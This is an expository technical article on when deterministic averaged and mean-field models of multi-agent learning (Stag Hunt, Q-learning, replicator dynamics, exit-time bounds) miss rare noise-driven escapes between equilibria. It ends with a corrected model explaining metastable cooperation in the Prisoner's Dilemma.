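# When averaged models of learning miss rare, noise-driven behaviour in groups of agents

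## What an averaged model of learning is, and what it leaves out

In multi-agent learning, several agents adjust their behaviour from experience while the others around them do the same. The agents can be animals, people or computer programs. Each adjustment is partly random, because it depends on which action the agent happened to try, which partner it met and what the environment did next. To make the process easier to analyse, researchers often replace each random adjustment with its expected value. This gives a deterministic equation, called an averaged model, that they can solve or plot. A mean-field model is an averaged model for many agents, in which each agent responds to the population's overall distribution of behaviour rather than to particular individuals.

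These models come from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread through a population. Since the late 1990s they have also been a standard tool for analysing reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They usually describe the typical course of learning well, but some events happen only because of noise, which an averaged model leaves out.

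### The Stag Hunt

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau, where hunters can bring down a deer only together but anyone can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers on it:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
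|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Let N agents play this game over and over in random pairs, and let x be the share of them that hunts stag. A stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so stag pays only if more than three quarters of the population hunts it. (Payoffs differ between authors. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the lone stag hunter 1 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold to two thirds.)

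A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. The Stag Hunt has one where everybody hunts stag, another where everybody hunts hare, and an unstable third where each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known model of the conflict between private and common interest. In the version that Bloembergen and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the better reply to either action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Because a population playing the Stag Hunt can settle at either of two equilibria, it makes sense to ask whether it will stay at the one it reaches.

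For the Stag Hunt the most common averaged model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4x-3).$$

The right-hand side is positive when x is above 3/4 and negative when x is between 0 and 3/4, so a population that starts at 90% stag moves up to 100%, and one that starts at 70% falls to zero. The states x = 1 and x = 0 are attractors, meaning states (or, in other games, cycles) that the averaged model settles into. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of all-stag is everything above 3/4. Under this equation, a population that starts at x = 1 stays there forever, and Skyrms states that there is also no way to get from hare hunting to stag hunting.

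Real agents can make both moves. Suppose twenty agents all hunt stag, but each occasionally tries a hare. In most rounds, at most one agent does so. That agent earns 3, while a stag hunter can expect nearly 4, so it has good reason to go back. But if six agents happen to try hare around the same time, the stag share falls to 70%, and stag earns 2.8 on average while hare earns 3. Agents who learn from those payoffs will move towards hare, which makes stag worse still, so the learning that used to hold the population at all-stag now carries it to all-hare. This coincidence is very unlikely in any one round, but over an unlimited number of rounds it will occur. A move like this out of an attractor's basin, which the averaged model does not allow, is called an escape.

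The example depends on agents occasionally experimenting. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that under Cross learning, a simple learning rule, an agent's behaviour stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. If a population of such agents reached exactly all-stag, with no errors and no exploration, it would stay there, as the equation predicts.

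### How the agents learn

Q-learning is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that recurs most often in this literature. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, its running estimate of how much reward that action will bring. After it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, it revises the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

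The bracket is the surprise, the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it expected. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new experience. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes α as the amount of old experience that each update removes. The agent also needs to explore, or it might never discover that a neglected action is good. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Under Boltzmann (or softmax) exploration, it chooses each action with a probability that grows with its estimate, and a temperature parameter sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice.

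An example from the Stag Hunt shows how the learning rate affects escapes. The game has only one situation, and with γ = 0 the update reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. Suppose an agent values stag at 4 and hare at 3, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If it hunts stag and meets a hare hunter, it gets nothing, and its estimate for stag drops to 3.6. A second such meeting in a row lowers the estimate to 3.24, and a third lowers it to 2.92, which is below the value of hare. The agent then switches to hare, so the others have one more hare hunter among their possible partners. If one partner in twenty hunts hare, the average reward for stag is 3.8, still above the value of hare, so a calculation with averages predicts no switch. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same agent would need 29 bad meetings in a row to switch.

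### From random updates to a smooth equation

The equation for the Stag Hunt follows from Cross learning, a rule even simpler than Q-learning. A Cross learner keeps only a probability for each action, with no estimates of reward. After each action, it raises that action's probability in proportion to the reward received. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so we divide the payoffs by four. Hunting stag together then gives a reward of 1, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare gives 3/4.

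**Write the random update.** Let the agent hunt stag with probability x and its partner with probability y. If the agent hunts stag and receives r, then x rises by αr(1 − x). If it hunts hare and receives r, then x falls by αrx. That leaves three possible outcomes:

- with probability xy, stag meets stag and x rises by α(1 − x);
- with probability x(1 − y), stag meets hare, the reward is zero and x does not move;
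- with probability 1 − x, the agent hunts hare and x falls by ¾αx.

**Take its expectation.** Multiply each change by its probability and add:

$$E[\Delta x] = \alpha\,x(1-x)\left(y-\tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

The averaged model leaves out the random outcomes and keeps only the agent's average drift, which is towards stag when its partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time and away from it otherwise.

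As the step size α goes to zero, with time rescaled so that one unit always contains 1/α updates, the small jumps merge into a continuous motion, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(y − ¾). If all agents behave alike, then y = x. Returning the payoffs to their original scale multiplies the right-hand side by four, which gives the equation above.

With any number of actions the same steps lead to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\big[f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big],$$

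where $x_i$ is the probability of action i, $f_i$ its expected payoff and $\bar f$ the average payoff over all actions. This is the replicator equation. Biologists had used it to describe how a type of animal becomes more common when its fitness exceeds the population average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that it also describes a single learner changing its mind, so that the "population" can be the set of actions inside one agent's head. Bloembergen and colleagues checked the match by simulation. They ran pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a zero-sum game, and the learners' paths lay on top of the replicator equation's.

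The noise disappears as the learning rate α shrinks toward zero because the random errors in an agent's updates partly cancel. Over T units of rescaled time the agent makes T/α updates, each with an independent random error of order α. The sum of these errors grows only with the square root of their number, so the accumulated noise is about √(αT). Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the noise by a factor of 10. The average drift over the same period does not depend on α.

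Both the argument and the theorem hold T fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the theorem as convergence of the learning process to the replicator equation over any fixed finite time horizon. This implies nothing about an agent that keeps learning indefinitely at a small but constant rate. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, considers Cross learners that have almost learned an equilibrium in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, as in all-stag. Under the replicator equation they go on to learn it fully, but the actual learners are not guaranteed to. An agent that hunts stag with probability 0.95 still hunts hare from time to time, and because hunting hare is always rewarded, each hare makes the agent more likely to hunt hare again.

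Another way to remove the noise is to keep the step size as it is and have each agent average over more interactions before it updates. The number of interactions is called the batch size. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, let the batch size go to infinity, so that every agent holds its behaviour fixed, observes exactly what that behaviour earns on average, and then makes one finite update. The method works for Q-learning and two related algorithms, and it covers games whose environment changes state. The result is a map from one update to the next instead of a smooth flow, and the two kinds of model can behave quite differently.

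### Where the noise comes from

In practice, steps, batches and populations are all finite. The most obvious source of randomness is that agents sample their actions. An agent that hunts stag 95% of the time must still either hunt stag or not in each round, and so must its partner. Exploration adds more randomness, but it also has an average effect, because a population that explores 5% of the time keeps making mistakes. An averaged model can include the average rate of these mistakes, but it leaves out the variation around that rate, such as a round in which six agents explore at once.

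Larger batches reduce this variation within each agent's updates. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that for Q-learners the variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where B is the batch size. In agents built on neural networks, the random selection of data for each training step adds similar variation.

The share of agents doing any one thing fluctuates less in a larger population. Suppose each agent independently hunts hare by mistake 5% of the time. The stag share then averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points for 20 agents but only 0.49 for 2,000. The three-quarters threshold is about four standard deviations away in the small group and about 41 in the large one. Population size has much less effect on what an individual agent experiences, because it still meets one partner at a time and may meet three hare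 hunters in a row. Mean-field models depend on the population being large, and Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers often apply them where it isn't. If everyone follows the equilibrium of the infinite population, an agent among n can gain at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ by deviating. Before any problem-specific constant, that is 0.32 for ten agents and 0.03 for a thousand. Typical benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning have between two and 25 agents, so the bound guarantees very little for them.

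Environments are also random, so the same action in the same situation may lead to a different situation next time. A large population averages out this randomness if each pair of agents has its own environment, but not if everyone shares one. If disease thins the herd and a joint stag hunt yields only 2 this season, hare becomes the better choice for every agent at once, however many agents there are. Economists call this an aggregate shock, and *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) treats the replicator equation with aggregate shocks as a separate model from the one in which noise comes from pairwise imitation. An agent can smooth out shared shocks only by averaging over time, in batches long enough to span many independent seasons. A large population also fails to average out mistakes that all agents make for the same reason, because the square-root rule assumes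 that their errors are independent.

### Three kinds of failure

An averaged model can be wrong about the average itself. For example, the usual model of Q-learning assumes that the agent updates its estimates for all actions at every step, but the agent updates only the estimate for the action it just took. Adding more agents does not fix this error, because the model's equation is not the expectation of the algorithm they run.

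An averaged model may also predict the average correctly but leave out fluctuations that matter. Often these only scatter the system around the predicted path. Sometimes, though, the averaged model spirals into a resting point while noise keeps the real system circling it, a pattern called a quasi-cycle. Barfuss and colleagues point to earlier work in which such noise-driven oscillations substantially changed the outcome of learning. A natural way to include the fluctuations is a diffusion approximation, which keeps the average change and adds Gaussian noise of the right variance. Geng, Barfuss and Chen build one for Q-learners on a network in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, on the grounds that deterministic mean-field limits leave out the randomness of exploration, of changing environments and of who each agent's neighbours are.

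Before a rare escape, the system stays close to the path the averaged model predicts for a very long time, until a run of coincidences moves it into another basin. Escapes also depend on scale differently from ordinary fluctuations. In the Stag Hunt that Geng, Chen and colleagues studied, the rate of jumps between the two equilibria falls exponentially with batch size. Quadrupling the batch halves the ordinary fluctuations. If the jump rate were purely exponential in batch size, quadrupling the batch would also raise the waiting time for a jump to the fourth power, turning 100 updates into 100 million.

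The three failures look different when the real algorithm is simulated many times at smaller and smaller learning rates. A gap between the runs and the equation that persists as the learning rate falls suggests that the average is wrong. A spread between runs that narrows with the square root of the learning rate is ordinary fluctuation. Escapes appear as a few runs that end far from the rest, and they are easy to miss in a plot of only the mean. For example, if nineteen runs finish at all-stag and one finishes at all-hare, the mean is 95% stag, which looks like harmless exploration even though none of the twenty runs ended with that mix.

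This is why escapes matter for safety. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that predictions from averaged models can disagree with what actual agents do, and that unstable learning is a particular problem in safety-critical uses. Testing can miss rare failures because most test runs are typical. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which two players learned from randomly sampled actions, with 4,000 runs at each step size and the same amount of rescaled time for every run. The players reached the target equilibrium in 94.5% of runs at a step size of 1, 98.3% at 0.5, 99.9% at 0.2, and 100% at 0.1 or below. A tester who tried the 0.2 setting twenty times would very probably have seen no failures. Even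 4,000 successes in 4,000 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,300, or about 75 failures in 100,000 uses.

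## How long an averaged model stays accurate

Over any fixed period, a large enough population stays close to the path its averaged model predicts. The mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved this for a broad class of random jump processes in 1970, and several economists proved versions for learning and evolution in games in the 1990s. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) then showed, in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, that the probability of the population straying from the path by more than a set distance falls exponentially with the population's size.

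### The bound over a fixed time

In their model, each role in a game has a population of N agents, and every agent has one current strategy. Time advances in steps of 1/N. At each step one randomly chosen agent reviews its strategy and may switch, which changes the population shares by 1/N. With a single population, each agent therefore reviews once per unit of time on average, however many agents there are. The expected change per unit of time in state x is F(x), and the averaged model is dx/dt = F(x). The bound is

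$$\Pr\Big[\max_{0\le t\le T}\|X^N(t)-\xi(t)\|\ge\varepsilon\Big]\;\le\;2m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2cN},\qquad c=\frac{e^{-2\lambda T}}{8T\,\Gamma}.$$

- $X^N(t)$ is the actual state of the population at time t, and $\xi(t)$ is the averaged model's state from the same starting point. The distance between them is the largest error in any strategy's share.
- T is the time span and ε is the error to be ruled out.
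- m is the number of shares that can vary independently, which is 1 for a single population with two strategies.
- λ measures how sharply the drift changes from state to state. If two states differ by δ, their drifts differ by at most λδ.
- Γ equals (√2 + ‖F‖)², where ‖F‖ is the largest size of the drift. It limits how far a single step can depart from its expected value.

The bound applies once N is at least (4λT/ε)e^{λT}.

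The time span enters c twice because the error has two sources. The first is accumulated noise, which exceeds η at some point before T with probability at most 2m·exp(−η²N/(2TΓ)). This bound accounts for the T in the denominator of c. The second is drift. Once noise pushes the population off the predicted path, the drift there differs from the drift on the path and can widen the gap. In the worst case the gap grows at rate λ, so an error of η becomes ηe^{λT}. To keep the final error below ε, the accumulated noise must stay below about ½εe^{−λT}. Substituting that value for η in the probability bound gives the formula for c.

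The Stag Hunt shows how fast the guarantee weakens. Suppose a reviewing agent compares its payoff with an aspiration level drawn at random between 0 and 4, and copies a randomly chosen member of the population if it is dissatisfied. Benaïm and Weibull show that this rule leads to the replicator equation, here running at a quarter of its usual speed. Then λ = 0.75 and Γ ≈ 2.4. To push the probability of a 10-point error in the stag share below 1%, the bound requires these populations:

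| Time span T (average reviews per agent) | Agents required by the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 92 million |
| 10 | 330 billion |

The averaged model can be accurate with far fewer agents than the bound requires. With 1,000 agents and T = 1, the standard deviation of the stag share is under two percentage points, so a 10-point error is very unlikely. The bound requires so many agents because its proof assumes that every error grows at the fastest possible rate for the whole period. As a result, the time span it covers grows only with the logarithm of N.

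The proof also works only if the drift has no sudden jumps. In the working-paper version, Benaïm and Weibull (2000) point out that this condition excludes agents who choose the exact best reply apart from occasional errors, because their behaviour changes abruptly when a different strategy becomes the best reply. The condition allows agents whose choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. By the same reasoning, Boltzmann exploration fits the theorem more easily than ε-greedy exploration.

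For a single learner, the reciprocal of the learning rate has the same role as N, but the limits of small learning rate and large N are distinct, and Garrido-Merchán treats them separately.

### Staying near an attractor

Near an attractor the drift pulls the population back, so errors have less chance to build up. Benaïm and Weibull use this to get a much longer guarantee. They take a region around the attractor, inside its basin, such that the averaged model carries every point of the region at least a distance ε inside its edge within one unit of time. The population can then leave only if it strays by ε during some single unit of time. The fixed-time bound with T = 1 limits the probability of that to 2me^{−aN}, where a = ε²c. Adding up the units gives

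$$\Pr[\tau\le t]\le 2m(t+1)e^{-aN},\qquad E[\tau]\ge\frac{e^{aN}}{4m}-1.$$

Here the exit time τ is the time until the population leaves the region. The probability that it has left by time t grows at most in proportion to t, whereas the error in the earlier argument could grow exponentially with t.

With the illustrative values m = 1 and a = 0.01, the mean exit time is at least 36 time units for 500 agents, about 5,500 for 1,000 and 120 million for 2,000. For 100 agents the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

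This result supports the use of averaged models, since a large population that starts in a basin will settle near its attractor and probably stay there for longer than anyone will observe it. But for every finite N the guarantee holds only for a limited time, and the averaged model cannot be used to determine how long. Two attractors can look equally stable in a plot of the averaged dynamics but have very different exit times. The constant a from this proof is only a lower bound on the true exponent, and finding the exponent itself requires calculating the most likely route out of the basin.

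The result is a lower bound, so it does not establish that an escape ever happens. Whether one does depends on the learning rule. If every switch always has some positive probability, the population will eventually leave any basin that isn't the whole space. If agents only imitate one another, once everyone hunts stag they always will, because there are no hare hunters left to copy. Imitation also affects mixed populations, because a strategy that dies out can never return. Benaïm and Weibull show that a finite population of imitators ends up with a single strategy in each role, with probability one, provided that agents using a strategy can always abandon it while others use something else. This happens even where the averaged model predicts a stable mixture, though they add that in a large population it may take too long to matter in practice.

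A state is called metastable if it lasts far longer than ordinary learning takes but eventually ends. Whether it counts as stable depends on how long the observer watches.

### The order of the limits

Suppose that agents in the Stag Hunt occasionally choose at random, so the population can reach any state from any other, and that 90% of them hunt stag at the start. The quantity of interest is the probability that most agents hunt stag at time T.

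If N goes to infinity first, this probability tends to 1 for every T, and it stays at 1 when T then goes to infinity. A population that starts at 10% stag likewise stays with hare forever, so the starting point decides the outcome. If T goes to infinity first, with N fixed, the population moves between the equilibria repeatedly and the starting point no longer matters. The probability becomes the long-run share of time the population spends at stag. As N then grows, that share typically tends to 0 or 1, depending on which equilibrium is harder to leave.

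Monmarché (2025), in *Long-time propagation of chaos and exit times for metastable mean-field particle systems*, studies a physical model in which N particles move randomly in a landscape with two identical valleys, and each particle is also drawn towards the group's average position. When the noise is weak, the infinite-population equation has a stable solution on the left, its mirror image on the right, and an unstable solution in the middle. If N is infinite, a group that starts on the right stays there forever. If N is finite, however large, the probability that the group is on the right approaches one half in the long run, by symmetry.

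Monmarché proves that the infinite-population description is still accurate for times exponential in N, almost up to the mean exit time. The standard worst-case argument guarantees accuracy only for times of order ln N. He also proves that the exit time approximately follows an exponential distribution, so a group that has stayed in one valley for a long time is no more likely to leave soon than one that has just arrived. His particles settle quickly and switch valleys very rarely, as the learning agents do, although the particles do not learn.

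Real runs have finite populations and finite lengths, so the averaged model's accuracy depends on how a run's length compares with the exit time. If the mean exit time is a million updates and exit times are exponentially distributed, about 1% of runs of 10,000 updates will contain an escape, compared with 63% of runs of a million updates. With the same agents, game and learning rule, the averaged model therefore describes nearly all of the short runs correctly but is wrong about most of the long ones.

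This assumes steps of constant size. Benaïm and Weibull contrast their process with fictitious play, in which agents respond to the frequencies of all past actions. Each new round changes those frequencies less than the one before, so the process slows down. A learning rate of 1/k at step k has the same effect. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so the drift can still carry the agent any distance, but the sum of 1/k² is finite, so the total variance of the remaining noise shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 steps, all future noise together has a standard deviation of about 0.01 times that of a single full-sized update. Near an attractor, the chance of an escape falls so quickly that the agent will probably never leave. With a constant learning rate, the chance per unit of time does not fall, and escapes continue for as long as the agent learns. A decreasing rate also makes the effects of early noise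 permanent, and the agent adapts ever more slowly if its partners or its environment change. If the rate decreases slowly enough, for instance in proportion to 1/ln k, escapes can still continue indefinitely.

### Unstable, neutral and stable points

An averaged model also has resting points that are not attractors. According to the equation, a population that starts exactly at one stays there, and Benaïm and Weibull prove that the time it takes to leave grows without limit as N increases. Unstable and stable points differ in how fast this time grows.

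Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, measured the difference. Their learners score each action by the total it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. They choose actions by a softmax rule with a small sensitivity β and update their scores in batches of size B.

Two such learners play Hawk-Dove, a contest over a resource worth 1. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, two Doves share equally, and two Hawks fight and lose ½ each. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of playing Hawk. The averaged model is

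$$\dot x=\beta x(1-x)\left(\tfrac12-y\right),\qquad \dot y=\beta y(1-y)\left(\tfrac12-x\right).$$

If both players start at 0.1, they stay identical under the equations and move to x = y = ½, where they remain. The simulated learners approach this point and then separate, until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Sampling errors determine which player does which.

To see how long this takes, write x = ½ + u and y = ½ + v for small u and v. Near the centre x(1−x) is about ¼, so the equations become du/dt = −(β/4)v and dv/dt = −(β/4)u. Subtracting one from the other, and writing d = (x − y)/√2 for the scaled difference between the players, gives

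$$\dot d=\lambda d+\zeta(t),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\beta}{4}.$$

The term ζ is the sampling noise, with variance σ²/B per unit of time and σ² = β²/64. Time here counts updates. Without noise, d = 0 is a solution forever. With noise, the players acquire a small difference of order 1/√B, and the drift then enlarges it exponentially. The mean time until |d| reaches a distance R is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\lambda R^2B}{\sigma^2}+\gamma_e+\ln 4\right],$$

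where γ_e ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For β = 0.01 and R = 0.1, this comes to about 1,870 updates with batches of 100 and 2,790 with batches of 10,000. A hundredfold increase in data per update delays the separation by only half. The simulations agree with the formula, and the time until both players settle on pure strategies also grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

If λ is zero, the drift neither enlarges nor corrects an error. The error then follows a random walk, and the time it takes to reach R, BR²/σ², is proportional to B. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues tested this in rock-paper-scissors, where a suitable rate of forgetting makes the centre neutral. A power law fitted to their simulated times had an exponent of 0.98, close to the predicted 1. The agreement was poorer in a game among ten players on a network, where the exponent was about 1.3. They attribute this discrepancy to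 approximations in the theory, though they averaged over only 20 runs.

If λ is negative, the drift works against every error. Their formula for this case comes from an evolutionary model of Hawk-Dove, with a single population of N individuals. Since everyone belongs to the same population, there are no separate x and y that could drift apart, and the 50–50 mixture is stable. The mean time to move a distance R away from it is approximately

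$$\frac{1}{2|\lambda|}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{w}}\;e^{w},\qquad w=\frac{|\lambda|R^2N}{\sigma^2}.$$

In this model, |λ| and σ² are both ¼. For R = 0.2, doubling the population from 200 to 400 raises the time from about 3,700 units to 7.9 million. If the same game is played between two separate populations of 400, one for each role, the same 50–50 resting point is unstable and the corresponding time is about 9.5 units.

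| Resting point | λ | How the time to leave grows | Effect of a tenfold larger N or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | positive | logarithmically | adds about 1.15/λ |
| Neutral | zero | linearly | multiplies the time by 10 |
| Stable | negative | exponentially | raises the main factor to the tenth power |

These formulas describe leaving a small neighbourhood where the drift is approximately linear. Leaving a stable point's whole basin of attraction takes longer and needs a different calculation.

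Runs also end differently in learning and in evolution. In evolution without mutation, one strategy can take over a whole finite population by chance alone, which is called fixation. The single Hawk-Dove population eventually becomes all Hawk or all Dove even though the drift pulls it towards an equal mixture. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues looked for the counterpart in learning, where a player becomes committed to one action. They found it only where the averaged model itself leads to pure strategies. In those cases, noise broke the tie between two identical players, and the drift then carried them to pure strategies.

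When players forget old payoffs at a constant rate, their scores cannot grow beyond a certain size, so the softmax rule always gives each action at least some minimum probability. In Hawk-Dove with slow forgetting, the players still adopt different roles, but each keeps using both actions. Once the rate of forgetting exceeds β/4, the centre becomes stable and the players fluctuate around it. These results come from simulations of one family of learning rules and may not apply to rules such as Cross learning, which has no such minimum probability.

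### Error bounds in mean-field reinforcement learning

In mean-field reinforcement learning, researchers compute an equilibrium policy for infinitely many agents and give it to all N real ones. The most that a single agent could then gain by deviating is the policy's exploitability. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how it depends on the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Their upper bound is of order

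$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L},$$

or H³/√N if L = 1. The constant L is the largest factor by which one step can enlarge a difference between two population distributions, so it has a similar role to λ in the fixed-time bound. Suppose the tolerated exploitability stays the same while the horizon doubles from 10 steps to 20. If L is well below 1, the bound requires about 16 times as many agents. It requires 64 times as many if L = 1, and 17 million times as many if L = 2.

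Yardim and colleagues show that such a bound is not too cautious in the worst case, although the one in the Stag Hunt calculation was. They construct a game with six states and two actions in which exploitability is proportional to the horizon H, the worst possible up to a constant factor, unless N is at least of order 2^H. The agents start in two groups, Left and Right, and the next group an agent joins depends steeply on how the population is divided. In an infinite population, the division returns to exactly half and half every second step. In a finite one, chance makes one group larger by a fraction of order 1/√N, and this imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. For a million agents, the imbalance starts near one in a thousand and becomes large after eight to ten steps. All the agents then gather on one side, within a time of order log N.

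Here too the population leaves an unstable point in logarithmic time, but within a single episode rather than over the course of learning. The equilibrium policy is optimal for a population that stays evenly divided, but the real population does not. Yardim and colleagues remark that a different policy would have low exploitability per step, of order (log N)/H. The finite game therefore has a good policy, but solving the infinite-population model gives the wrong one.

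Games without a fixed end behave similarly, with 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon for a discount factor γ. If the population dynamics never enlarge a difference, the error is at most of order (1−γ)^{−3}/√N. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the number of agents needed to guarantee a given error by a million. Without that condition, the error in some games falls no faster than N^{−log₂(1/γ)}. At γ = 0.99, halving this lower limit would take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many agents, compared with four times under the usual square-root rule.

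More recent guarantees look better because they assume that differences do not grow too much. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) covers systems in which only some agents act at each step. It obtains an error of order 1/√N if the population's influence on each agent's transitions is weak enough. The weaker this influence, the fewer agents need to act at once. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method meant for thousands of agents, has an error bound that grows with H². Its proof contains the same exponential factor as the worst-case argument, but a separate assumption keeps that factor bounded.

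Both results are consistent with the lower bound of Yardim and colleagues, whose game violates conditions of this kind. Simulating the policy from two slightly different population distributions can give some indication of which case applies to a given application. If the difference between the distributions grows from step to step, adding agents will keep the averaged model accurate for only slightly longer.

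## Errors that come from averaging the wrong quantity

The error bounds of Benaïm and Weibull apply when the averaged model's drift is the true expected change in the agents' behaviour. The usual averaged models of Q-learning do not meet this condition, and this can cause large errors. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma studied in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025), Q-learners cooperated for about two million steps and then stopped, while the usual models have both players mostly defecting within a few hundred. A better deterministic model reproduces the cooperation without noise, even though the cooperation looks like a state that noise eventually destroyed. Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig (2026) published the analysis in a journal as *Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*.

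### Two ways to average Q-learning

A Q-learner revises only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Let π(a) be the probability that it takes action a, f(a) the expected payoff of a against the partner's current behaviour, and V the agent's highest current estimate. The algorithm and the two averaged models then compare as follows:

| | Change in Q(a) at each step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning itself | α[r + γV − Q(a)] if the agent took a, otherwise 0 |
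| Usual averaged models | α[f(a) + γV − Q(a)] for every action |
| Corrected averaged model | απ(a)[f(a) + γV − Q(a)] for every action |

The two models differ only in the factor π(a) in the last row. An agent that defects once in a hundred steps corrects its estimate for defection at a hundredth of the speed it would in the usual models.

Leaving out the factor makes the mathematics much simpler. Under Boltzmann exploration, the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between its estimates. In the usual models the term γV adds the same amount to every estimate, so it cancels, and the discount factor disappears from any game with a single situation. What remains is an equation for the probabilities alone, which Tuyls and colleagues derived in 2003:

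$$\frac{d\pi_a}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\pi_a\big[f_a-\bar f\big]+\alpha\,\pi_a\sum_b\pi_b\ln\frac{\pi_b}{\pi_a}.$$

Here T is the temperature. The first term is the replicator equation, and the second comes from exploration and pushes the agent towards using all actions equally. According to Goll and colleagues, the derivation relied on an unstated assumption that the agent updates every estimate at every step.

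The infinite-batch model of Barfuss and colleagues also updates every estimate, but this is justified because an infinite batch contains every action that has positive probability. The model is therefore correct for an agent that learns from very large batches. Goll and colleagues object to its use for ordinary Q-learning, where the batch is a single interaction. They cite later work by Barfuss in which the model agreed well with simulations for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not for smaller ones.

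Once the factor π(a) is included, γV no longer cancels, because it enters the two actions' estimates at different rates. A model of two agents with two actions each must then track four estimates instead of two probabilities, and the outcome depends on both the discount factor and the initial estimates. Hu and colleagues included the update frequencies in a population model in 2022, but only for a discount factor of zero.

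### The test case

Goll and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Bloembergen and colleagues (3, 0, 5 and 1). The learning rate is 0.01, the temperature 1 and the discount factor 0.8.

In the usual models, both agents quickly settle into cooperating 22.7% of the time. Against a partner who cooperates with probability p, the payoff from defecting is 1 + p higher than the payoff from cooperating, so this resting point solves p = 1/(1 + e^{1+p}). Economists call it a logit quantal response equilibrium, in which each player judges the payoffs correctly and chooses the better action more often, but not always. It is stable at every temperature and every discount factor.

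The real algorithm behaved quite differently. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and estimates centred on zero. They moved to almost complete cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down into a lopsided phase, after which the two agents oscillated for the rest of the run. A second run, starting from 0.5 and 0.48, went straight to the lopsided phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps. These are single runs, and Goll and colleagues note that the timings vary between runs.

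### Why the cooperation lasts so long

The corrected update rule explains the two million steps. Both agents cooperate most of the time at first, so they update Q(C), their estimate for cooperation, at nearly every step. Q(C) rises towards 15, which is 3/(1 − 0.8), the discounted value of cooperating forever. The correct value of defecting once and then returning to cooperation is higher, at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But as Q(C) rises, the agents defect less often, so they make fewer of the updates that would correct Q(D), their estimate for defection.

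When we apply the rule numerically from the 0.9 and 0.7 start, the second agent's Q(D) stalls at about 2.6 while Q(C) approaches 15. With a gap of 12.4 and a temperature of 1, that agent defects with probability e^{−12.4}, or about once in 250,000 steps. Each defection raises Q(D) by 0.01 × (17 − 2.6), about 0.14, which makes the next one 15% more likely. The expected wait for each defection falls from about 250,000 steps to 217,000, then 188,000 and so on, and the waits add up to 1.9 million steps. At that point Q(D) overtakes Q(C) and the agent starts to defect regularly.

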